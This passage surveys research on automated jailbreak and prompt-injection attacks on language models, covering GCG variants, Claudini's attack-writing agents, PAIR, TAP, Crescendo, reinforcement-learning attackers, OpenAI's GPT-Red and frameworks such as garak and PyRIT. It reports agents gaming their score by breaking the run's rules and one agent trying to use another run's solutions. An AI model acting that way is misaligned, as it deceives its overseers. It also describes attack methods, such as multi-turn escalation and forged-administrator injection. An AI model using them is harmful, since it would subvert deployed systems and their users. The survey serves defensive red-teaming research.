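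Most of these papers report an improvement over GCG, but the total progress is smaller than the number of papers suggests. *Claudini* ran the collection on one task with equal computing power, and plain GCG came eighth of 33 entries. Its average loss was 4.43, compared with 3.23 for the best entry and 11.0 for *Faster-GCG*. When an automatic tuning program adjusted GCG's settings, its loss fell to 3.26, about level with the best untuned successor. A new method that beats GCG at its default settings may therefore have no advantage over a tuned GCG. The test removed features designed specifically for jailbreaks, so methods that ranked low may still be useful in practice.

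Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally prefer methods that work on the text directly. But their gradient attack against a defence that adds a protective prompt had a 96 percent success rate on a standard set of harmful requests.

### When a string works on another model

An attacker who searches on a surrogate needs the string to transfer to the real target. Zou and colleagues searched for strings on small open-weight models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then tested them on five commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

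| Target | No string | One string | Any of four strings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 29% | 47% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 38% | 48% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 36% | 66% |

The last column allows up to four tries at each request, and PaLM-2 also got eight chances to answer each time. Even so, the results were remarkable for strings made without any contact with the targets. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models did badly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which made it an unusually good surrogate. They also found that a longer search can hurt transfer, which improved during the first half of a run and then declined while the loss on the surrogates kept falling slightly. This suggests that the string was adapting to the surrogates' peculiarities.

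Jailbreak strings worked less well in later tests. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested them on 13 open models and found that they did not transfer consistently from one model to another. Models trained on preferences between answers were very hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran on the model itself. *Snare* (2026) reports that transfer drops sharply even between a model and a lightly retrained copy of it.

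Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside models to find out why strings that jailbreak one model sometimes work on others. They used GCG to make 10,000 strings for each of four small models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then measured each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A model is more likely to refuse when its activity is further along this direction.

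Two measurements predicted transfer well. A request was easier to jailbreak if the activity it produced lay less far along the refusal direction, and a string worked on more requests if it pushed the activity further back along that direction. For example, if a request scores 5 on this direction and adding a string lowers the score to 1, the string's push is 4. Shifts in other directions mattered less, and their effect depended on the model. Similarity of meaning between two requests accounted for at most 5 percent of the variation in whether a string made for one worked on the other.

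The four models also differed in how well strings made on them worked on other models. Strings made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama. This is only one pair, but it fits the measurements, since a string that overcomes a strong tendency to refuse should more than overcome a weaker one.

In the most recent of these tests, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026) planted prompt-injection strings in the emails and files that an AI agent reads, and counted a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. Attacks made on small open models such as Qwen3-4B often worked on new tasks for the same model, but they did not transfer to GPT-5. Making an agent send an email with the right contents is harder than making a chatbot agree to a request, so the fall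 since 2023 is not due only to better models. Transfer would still have been a poor way to attack GPT-5, but an attacker whose target is open-weight does not need it.

Even on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in only 24 percent of attempts, despite having full access to the weights. A method that uses another language model to write the injections succeeded in 45 percent without access to the weights.

Hofer and colleagues also faced a problem that image attacks do not have. The search works on tokens, but the attacker delivers text, which the model may divide into different tokens. For instance, a search might produce "pur" followed by "ple", while the model processes "purple" as one token. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back.

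### Agents that write the search program

In *Claudini*, AI agents design the search. An agent receives the code of the 33 earlier methods, their results, and a script that tests any new method within a fixed amount of computation. It reads the results, writes a new search program, runs it on a graphics processor, studies the outcome and tries again, usually about 100 times. The agent writes only the program that searches for jailbreaks, not the jailbreaks themselves, and is scored on that program's token-forcing loss. Most of the runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

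The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI that reads a policy and a message and decides whether the message is safe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested those methods on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, running a new search for a 30-token string for each one. An attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the request safe.

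| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on the 40 test requests | Test requests passed as safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG (best earlier method) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's method, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's method, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The earlier methods did better on the development request and worse on the rest, so the agent's advantage is consistency. The second run had no access to the first run's findings and produced a very different algorithm, which makes a lucky discovery less likely.

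The top two methods, the agent's and I-GCG, succeeded on 32 and 19 of the 40 requests. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be about 65 to 90 percent for the agent's method and 33 to 63 percent for I-GCG, so the agent's lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers also reported whichever of each run's methods did best on these same 40 requests, which somewhat inflates the winner's score. An earlier version of *Claudini* reported 40 percent for the agent's method and at most 10 percent for existing ones, so the ratio has shrunk from at least four to less than two.

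A request that fools the classifier must also get past the refusals of the model the classifier protects, with 30 tokens of near-gibberish still attached.

The second experiment tested whether an agent could find methods that work on models it had never attacked. The task was to find a 15-token string that makes a model produce ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning for a method to exploit, so only a better search can lower the loss. The agent worked on three models in turn, moving on when progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers ran the automatic tuning program for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. The agent's sixth method beat the best tuned result.

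The table shows the average loss on new random targets. The agent had not worked on either of the last two models.

| Target model | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | Agent's method (version 82) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |

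The agent's method has a large advantage on average, but the advantage depends on the model. The method was far ahead on Qwen and on Llama-3, which the agent had not worked on, but it did worse than plain GCG on Llama-2, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments there.

The researchers then tried these methods on Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. No agent had worked on this model or on prompt injection before. An injection succeeded if it made the model print one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best method from Claude Opus 4.6 and the best from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, each succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best tuned earlier method succeeded on 82 percent. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's method succeeded on 92 percent and Claude's on 84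 percent.

Making a model print one word is easier than making an agent misuse a tool. The test also fed the tokens directly to the model, without the check that Hofer and colleagues used, so some of the successful strings might fail if an attacker pasted them into a web page as text.

### What the agents took from the library

The agents produced few new ideas. They mostly combined parts of published methods and then adjusted the settings, and more than half of their versions differ from an earlier one only in settings. Claude and Kimi, working separately, arrived at the same combination of two published techniques. The new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing a few tokens at random and continuing from there.

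To see how much the collection mattered, the researchers repeated the random-token task on Qwen-2.5-7B with agents that started from GCG alone but could still use the internet.

| Agent | Best training loss with GCG only | Best training loss with all 33 methods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

The published code averages the loss over the target's tokens, so a loss of 2.12 means a typical probability of about 12 percent for each token the attacker wants, and a loss of 0.12 means about 89 percent. Without the library, Claude found Probe Sampling online and downloaded a small model to run it with, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The missing methods were all in public papers, so the library helped by providing them as working code in one format, with comparable scores. The comparison covers only two agents on one model, but both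 differences are large.

This makes a shared attack library more useful to both defenders and attackers than its designers could have expected. *Claudini* released its code and all the attacks the agents found. It argues that a new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated attack before anyone trusts it. (The section on restricting access discusses whether researchers should publish such code.)

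The agents needed supervision. In the first safeguard run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score. It used longer strings than the rules allowed, searched for random starting points that happened to score well, and began each search from the previous winner. The training loss fell sharply, but the methods did no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 took advantage of the string being longer than the target and put the target inside it. The researchers disallowed this because it solved the exercise without improving the search. During the test without the library, GPT-5.5 also found a Claude run sharing its processors and tried to build on Claude's solutions. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

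The agents were cheap. The researchers used ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, plus five A100 graphics processors per run. The attacks take more computation. Each search against the safeguard model had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which is about 16 minutes on one A100 at its theoretical top speed and longer in practice. All the methods also require white-box access, so *Claudini*'s results are strongest as evidence about open-weight models and as a warning to developers who test their own models with off-the-shelf attacks.

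### Agents against image defences, and against other agents

A year before *Claudini*, agents were much worse at this kind of work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of 75 defences against adversarial images and asked them to write attacks. Fifty-one of the defences were the original research code or other people's versions of it. The other 24 came from a self-study course that had rewritten published defences to be easy to analyse. An attack counted as a success if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half.

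Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defences (21 percent) and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75 percent) but only about 13 percent of the research code. Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none. To get this far, the researchers had to divide the job into four steps, which also shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the research code:

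- It got the defended model running in a usable form in 31 cases.
- It obtained usable gradients in 22.
- It made the fast gradient sign method work in 13.
- It extended this to a working PGD attack in 11.

Most failures happened before the attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Giving the agent a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence made no significant difference. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so cost was not an obstacle.

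*Claudini*'s agents did not have to do this repair work. They received working models, working gradients and a scoring script, and they looked for one algorithm that would work widely instead of a separate attack for each defence. The agents were also about a year newer. Comparing the two results therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from a simpler, better prepared task, and the 21 percent figure is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

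More recent projects apply the same loop to attacks written in ordinary language. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that generates jailbreak prompts. A fixed test runs the program against several models, three judges score the replies, and the agent keeps or undoes the edit.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) have their agent record both the attack and why it works. Before each attempt, the agent must state a weakness, the condition it depends on, and a result that would disprove the explanation. One such weakness is that a coding agent may accept a series of edits that each look routine but together remove a security check. The system keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations. It found 117 such weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, which the researchers ran with three Chinese models instead of the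 ones their makers supply.

Attacks built from these explanations succeeded 47.0 percent of the time on average with one attempt at each new test case, compared with 32.8 percent for the best competing search, an adapted version of *AutoRISE*. The comparison favours the new system because it used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to find its attacks, while its competitors used Qwen-3.7-Max. Replaying the attacks that came with the three test sets succeeded about 37 percent of the time on average, more than any competing search, and slightly outdid the new system on one set.

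The explanations help the attacks work on new cases. When Mao and colleagues removed the component that reviews the agent's reasoning every ten rounds, the success rate during the search barely changed (from 74.0 to 72.5 percent), but the success rate on new cases fell by almost 18 percentage points. Developers can also use the explanations to decide what to repair. Patches aimed at the conditions behind the weaknesses cut the attack success rate on one test set by 41 points, and did 14 points better than the strongest general-purpose defence.

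## Language models that write the attacks

A language model can write jailbreaks in ordinary language instead of searching for gibberish strings. This doesn't require gradients, only a model that can propose a prompt, read the reply and try something else. *Claudini* differs in that its agents write programs that search for jailbreaks.

### An attacker, a target and a judge

Most later tools follow the pattern of Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR connects three models:

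1. The attacker receives a goal and writes a prompt meant to make the target meet it.
2. The target answers. It sees only this prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether they amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they do not, the attacker receives the answer and the verdict, assesses whether the last change helped, and writes a revised prompt.

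The instructions for PAIR's attacker model come in three versions, based on logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate conversations for each goal and stopped each one after three attempts, so an attack took at most 90 queries, compared with 256,000 for GCG. They found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones, which suggests that PAIR's success depends more on starting over than on refining earlier prompts.

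Of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded with 88 against Vicuna, 73 against Gemini Pro, 48 against GPT-4, 4 against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. Of the plain-language PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27 percent also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4 percent of GCG's strings. GCG's strings transferred slightly better to GPT-3.5.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes four variations of each prompt. An evaluator model discards the variations that no longer match the original goal before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. If none scores 10, the ten best prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

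Mehrotra and colleagues tested their attack against GPT-4 Turbo on 50 requests, removing one part at a time to see what each contributed.

| Method | Requests answered | Average queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching accounts for most of the higher success rate. Discarding off-topic prompts mainly saves queries, but it also helps the search succeed, because off-topic prompts can otherwise fill all ten places in the next round. The attacker in these tests was Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model than its target.

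### Escalating over a conversation

PAIR and TAP put the whole request into one message, where a filter can look for it. Crescendo, the attack described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), spreads the request over several messages. It opens with a harmless general question about the subject, and each later message asks the model to go a little further with something it has just written. The user's messages barely mention the forbidden goal, and the harmful material builds up in the model's replies. Russinovich and colleagues say this works because language models tend to continue a pattern and give weight to recent text, especially text they produced themselves.

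If the model refuses, the attacker removes the refusal from the conversation by going back one step and rewording the last message. The researchers tried ten tasks on each of seven chat systems by hand, with at most four attempts at each task, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 pairings. In two of the 69, a separate filter on Gemini's output reacted, and the researchers confirmed the jailbreak through an interface without that filter. An output filter has an advantage against this attack because it checks what the model has written, so it can work even when the user's messages look harmless.

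Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack. An attacker model writes each question based on the conversation so far, while other models check whether the target has refused and how close its reply comes to the goal. On a standard set of requests, this tool outperformed earlier methods against GPT-4 by 29 to 61 percent. Russinovich and colleagues point out that a fixed list of prompts cannot test for such attacks, since every message depends on the target's previous reply.

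### Rewarding an attacker for success

All three methods leave the attacker's weights fixed, but reinforcement learning changes them to make successful kinds of prompt more likely. A common version compares several attempts at the same goal. For example, if the attacker writes four prompts and the judge scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25. Training makes the fourth prompt more likely because it scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the other three less likely. If all four fail, every score equals the average, so the scores give training no signal about which prompts to favor.

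An attacker model rewarded only for success can collect rewards by getting easier questions answered. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore also used a small classifier to check that each prompt still asks for what the goal specifies. In the last stage of training, a failed prompt earns nothing, while a successful one earns 1 point plus up to 1 more for how much its wording and meaning differ from the other prompts in its group. A successful near-copy therefore earns about half as much as a successful prompt unlike the rest.

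The bonus counters a feedback loop. Training makes the first prompt that works more likely, so the attacker tries it more often and collects the reward again, until it produces almost the same attack every time. Such an attacker can succeed often and still be a poor testing tool, because it shows the developer only one weakness. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made an 8-billion-parameter attacker more successful, even on goals absent from its training. But successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse on average than those from the best of the trained models.

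With the bonus, Guo and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 62 percent of goals against GPT-4o and 36 percent against Claude 3.5. The best competing method reached 49 and 25 percent.

An attacker model usually fails completely at first against a model with good safety training, so researchers need a way to produce some early successes. Guo and colleagues first trained their attacker against three weakened copies of the target, from the weakest to the strongest. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* increases the difficulty more gradually. The researchers start with the weakened copy described earlier and restore its refusals by one step each time the attacker's average score passes a threshold, until the attacker faces the original model.

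They tested this on requests for dangerous substances for which thousands of earlier attempts had all failed. In all twelve pairings of a request with a target, the gradual method had a higher success rate per try than training directly against the original, which found nothing in eleven of them. The gradual method's rates ranged from under 1 percent to 61 percent, so it solved the missing-reward problem, but some requests remained hard.

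The results changed when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. On 39 new requests to gpt-oss-120b, direct training succeeded in 56 percent of tries and the gradual method in 54 percent. Direct training probably did as well because a mixed set already contains some easy requests, which the attacker can learn from before it makes progress on the hard ones. On Gemma 4, the other target, direct training succeeded in only 7 percent of tries, compared with 44 percent for the gradual method. An older technique did better than both methods on each target. It samples replies from the weakened copy and scores a prompt by how likely the original model is to give those replies.

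These methods need the target's weights to make the weakened copies. Outsiders who can only query the strongest commercial models often find no successful attack to build on. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that earlier methods for handling scarce rewards fail against such models because the attacker finds no working prompt injection.

### How repeated tries add up

If each try has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 120 independent tries is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91 percent.

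Real attacks fall well short of this. *Red-TTT* measured how many of 200 harmful requests an attacker could get answered in one try and in 120 tries. The attacker was a fixed 7-billion-parameter model that wrote each prompt without seeing the earlier replies. The middle column shows the formula's prediction, which assumes that tries are independent and every request is equally hard.

| Target | One try | 120 tries, by the formula | 120 tries, measured |
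|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.5% | over 99% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% | 70% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% | over 99% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5% | over 99% | 27% |

The 1 percent for gpt-oss-20b is only two of 200 requests, so its predicted figure is rough. For the other targets, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

One reason is that requests are not equally hard. Suppose the 2 percent is an average, and half of the requests have a 4 percent chance per try while the other half have none. Then 120 tries succeed on about 50 percent of requests instead of 91. If 2 percent of requests always work and the rest never do, 120 tries succeed on the same 2 percent as a single try. For a given average, unequal chances always lower the total, because extra tries add little on requests that are already easy or impossible.

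*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance for each request as unknown and describes the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of requests that fall within N tries is then:

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, and the average chance per try is α ÷ (α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the average is again 2 percent, but about 60 percent of requests have a chance below one in a thousand per try. The formula then gives about 28 percent after 120 tries.

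Even this curve can be too smooth. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests worked on nearly every try, while a large share never worked in 100 tries, so the researchers had to add a separate group of requests with no chance of success to their model. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a different distribution and disputes earlier reports that success grows with the number of tries along a simple power law. The choice of distribution matters to anyone using results from 100 tries to predict what 10,000 would do, since curves that agree over the tested range can diverge beyond it.

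The other reason is that tries resemble each other. Prompts from one attacker with one set of instructions share ideas, and an idea that fails once will probably fail again in different words. The *Red-TTT* figures suggest how much variety helps. On a single try against Llama-3-8B, Guo and colleagues' attacker, which had been rewarded for diversity, did no better than the plain model (6 percent compared with 7.5). Over 120 tries, it reached 64.5 percent, compared with 49 percent for the plain model. Later tries can also be more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from each failure.

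More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong, and one false alarm is enough for an attack to count as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated harmful requests without changing them. Every request eventually counted as a success when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but only 50 percent did when a model graded the answers. In the same experiments, changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks.

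### Training during the attack

PAIR's attacker can learn from failures only by rereading them. *Red-TTT* uses them to retrain the attacker during the attack. For each request, the program adds a small set of trainable weights to the attacker. In each of 15 rounds, the attacker writes eight prompts, the target answers, and the program scores the answers and adjusts the added weights. After 120 prompts in all, it discards those weights and moves to the next request.

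The score has to distinguish between failures, because otherwise there is nothing to learn from before the first success. It combines a classifier's confidence that the reply does what the request asked with ratings of how convincing and specific the reply is. The program lowers those ratings if the prompt has drifted from the request.

The update also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which tries to raise the average score. An attacker needs only one success, so *Red-TTT* concentrates on the best prompts. It weights each prompt in proportion to exp(βrᵢ), where rᵢ is the prompt's score and β sets how strongly the update favours the top scores. For scores of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 9, 24 and 67 percent when β is 1, and 0.2, 5 and 95 percent when β is 3. Prompts with more than an equal share of the weight become more likely, and the others less likely. The program raises β from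 round to round, so the search starts broad and narrows.

Retraining the attacker raised the average success rate from 55.9 to 72.4 percent with the same 120 tries. The average covers twelve combinations of four targets and three kinds of attacker, and the gain in each was between 9 and 23 percentage points. The retrained attacker also succeeded on 23 to 69 percent of the requests on which the fixed attacker had failed. Against Llama-3-8B, the plain attacker needed about 17 times as many tries to do as well without retraining.

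The same classifier supplied part of the reward and helped count the final successes, so the attacker might just have learned to score well on it. The researchers therefore had a different model grade replies from the plain attacker's runs, and *Red-TTT* still did better. The gain seems fragile, however. In tests on one target, removing or replacing a single part of the method usually reduced the result to about the fixed attacker's level. The method needs an attacker model whose weights the user can change, although the target can be closed.

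PAIR and TAP did badly in the same comparison, with average success rates of about 14 and 15 percent for the same number of tries. This is weak evidence against them, because success rates for these tools depend heavily on which attacker model runs them and on who sets them up. On Llama-3-8B, *Red-TTT* reports 11 to 15 percent for PAIR and 7 to 9.5 percent for TAP, while Guo and colleagues measured 32.5 and 36 percent on the same target with requests from the same benchmark.

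### GPT-Red

The largest project of this kind is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models and has kept internal. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (15 July 2026), gives the main results, and a longer paper of the same name by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describes the training. The team started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a commercial release.

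GPT-Red learns by self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against each other. Most exercises are ordinary tasks for an AI agent, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code, and each task includes a place where an outsider could plant text.

1. The program picks a task, a defender model, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack and tests it on the defender. It sees what the defender did, and often how probable each token of the response was. It can revise the attack and test again.
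3. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real outsider could not reach, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns reward for resisting and for finishing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing to do anything.
6. Both models update their weights.

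Early versions of GPT-Red, trained against only one defender, converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so the attacker had to look for each one's weaknesses. After a trial run against nine defenders, attacks found for one often failed on the others. Keeping the defenders fixed while the attacker trained also worked less well, producing attackers that beat the defenders they had trained against but did worse against other models.

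The chance to test and revise also matters. For the same number of queries, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attacks in sequence than when it made independent attempts. *Red-TTT* found the opposite in its tests of PAIR and TAP. The attacker's strength may explain the difference, since *Red-TTT* used a 7-billion-parameter model, which may learn little from a long record of failures.

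OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, which were not part of its training. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, while the human competitors found one in 13 percent. GPT-Red's special training accounts for only part of the gap. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write attacks without testing them, and did much better once it could test them on the target. GPT-5.1 was also an easier target in one respect, because it was released before OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

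A second test targeted a real system, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on, with three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live agent by sending a message with forged details that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Few attackers would have such a good simulation of their target, but the test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live business system, a kind of target that few of the other studies tried.

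GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red also succeeded in harder ones. This suggests that GPT-Red's training helps most where simple attacks no longer work.

### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to produce training material. The company included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training and rewarded the model for resisting them. The finished model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. "Direct" here means, as it does for NIST, that the hostile text is in the chat itself. The text is meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's.

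One class of attack imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5 percent of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 96 percent. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce general ability or make the model refuse legitimate requests more often.

The 0.05 percent comes from the attacker whose output the model trained on. Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave a wider range of results.

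| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | 11% to almost 50% |
| Stored human attacks from the 2025 competition | 0% |

The third row gives the least favorable result and probably the most informative one. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one data set from each area of use out of training, along with all tasks in which an agent writes software. The model improved even on the tests it had not seen, so it had learned something more general than a list of attacks, but part of the protection did not carry over. The failure rates may be somewhat too high, since some of the grading was unreliable and the tests left out the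 other safeguards around a commercial model.

The zero success rate for human-written attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because the attacks come from a fixed list written for older models. As with Meta SecAlign, an attacker who searched for new attacks might do much better.

### Resistance to other attackers

Smaller experiments show that such resistance can be narrow. *CHASE* (2026) trained the same defender twice with the same procedure, once on attacks collected from PAIR and once on attacks from a model trained by reinforcement learning. The defender trained on PAIR's attacks resisted PAIR well but did much worse against other methods, including TAP, an extension of PAIR. Its training cut attack success rates by 29 percent on average, compared with 43 percent for the version trained on the reinforcement-learning model's attacks. Training against a varied attacker therefore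 gives broader protection, which supports OpenAI's approach, but that protection is still far from complete.

A defence that stops most single-message attacks can still fail against attacks spread over several messages. Circuit breakers, a defence that acts on a model's internal activity, had cut the success rate of several unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8 percent on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2 percent of automated Crescendo attacks, which use several messages, succeeded against a model with this defence, as scored by another model. The researchers did not always agree with the scorer, so they repeated five attacks by hand to confirm that the defence could fail.

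According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The very low failure rate on direct injections is therefore little guide to how GPT-5.6 would handle an attack like Crescendo. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes a separate effort on forbidden content. The company used more than 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that unlock many different requests. It planned to keep the searches running after release.

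*Climbing the Hill* notes that OpenAI has released neither the GPT-Red model nor the details of its training, so outside researchers cannot repeat the GPT-Red tests. They can attack GPT-5.6 with their own tools, but if those attacks failed, it would be hard to tell whether the model was well defended or the tools were too weak. The same uncertainty applies to the earlier trained attackers that found nothing against the strongest commercial models.

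## Red-teaming frameworks and how they score success

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. A red-teaming framework packages attacks such as GCG, Crescendo and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) together with tools that connect to the model, decide which attacks worked and record the results. The user picks attacks from a list and may never read the code behind them.

### The parts of a framework

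Most frameworks have the same six parts under different names. The table's examples come from two of the best-known frameworks, NVIDIA's scanner garak and Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Tool (PyRIT).

| Part | What it does | Name in garak | Name in PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Sends prompts to the system under test and returns the replies | Generator | Target |
| Attack library | Holds the prompts and attack methods | Probes | Datasets and attacks |
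| Input transformation | Rewrites a prompt before it goes out, for example by translating it | Buffs | Converters |
| Conversation manager | Chooses the next message in light of earlier replies | Adaptive probes | Multi-turn attacks |
| Judge | Decides whether the attack succeeded | Detectors | Scorers |
| Log | Stores prompts, replies and verdicts | Report and hit log | Memory |

To see how they fit together, suppose the developer of the model trained never to say "purple" wants to know whether it still follows that rule when asked a question in French.

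1. The attack library supplies a question: what colour do red and blue make?
2. A transformation translates the question into French.
3. The connector sends it to the model, which replies in French that the colour is "violet", the usual French word for purple.
4. The judge searches the reply for "purple", doesn't find it, and records a failed attack.
5. The conversation manager sends a follow-up asking for the answer in English. The model writes "purple", the judge records a success, and the manager ends the conversation.
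6. The log stores both messages, both replies and both verdicts.

If the developer meant the rule to cover the colour in any language, the judge was already wrong at step 4. Without the follow-up, the test would have recorded no violation. Anyone who adds a transformation therefore has to check that the judge can still interpret the replies.

Microsoft designed PyRIT's parts to be interchangeable, so a user can keep an attack and change the converter, the target or the scorer. The target can be a model or something else, such as a storage account that a model will later read from. PyRIT can write hostile text into that account to test for prompt injection.

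The conversation manager can change the result even if the attack method stays the same. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tested X-Teaming, a method that plans and revises an attack over several turns, on 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The original X-Teaming code succeeded on 65 percent of the requests. The paper's own framework, also called AJAR, ran the same method with a manager that can delete failed exchanges from the conversation the target sees, and succeeded on 76 percent. AJAR succeeded on 47 requests where the original code had failed, and in 36 of those cases it had first deleted part of the conversation.

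Results also depend on whether the connector is attached to a bare model or an agent. When Dou and Yang gave the target simulated tools to use, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 76 to 55.5 percent of requests and Crescendo's from 91 to 78 percent, while ActorAttack's rose from 51 to 56 percent. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up on which Crescendo and X-Teaming rely. A test of a bare model can therefore overstate or understate how vulnerable an agent built on it is.

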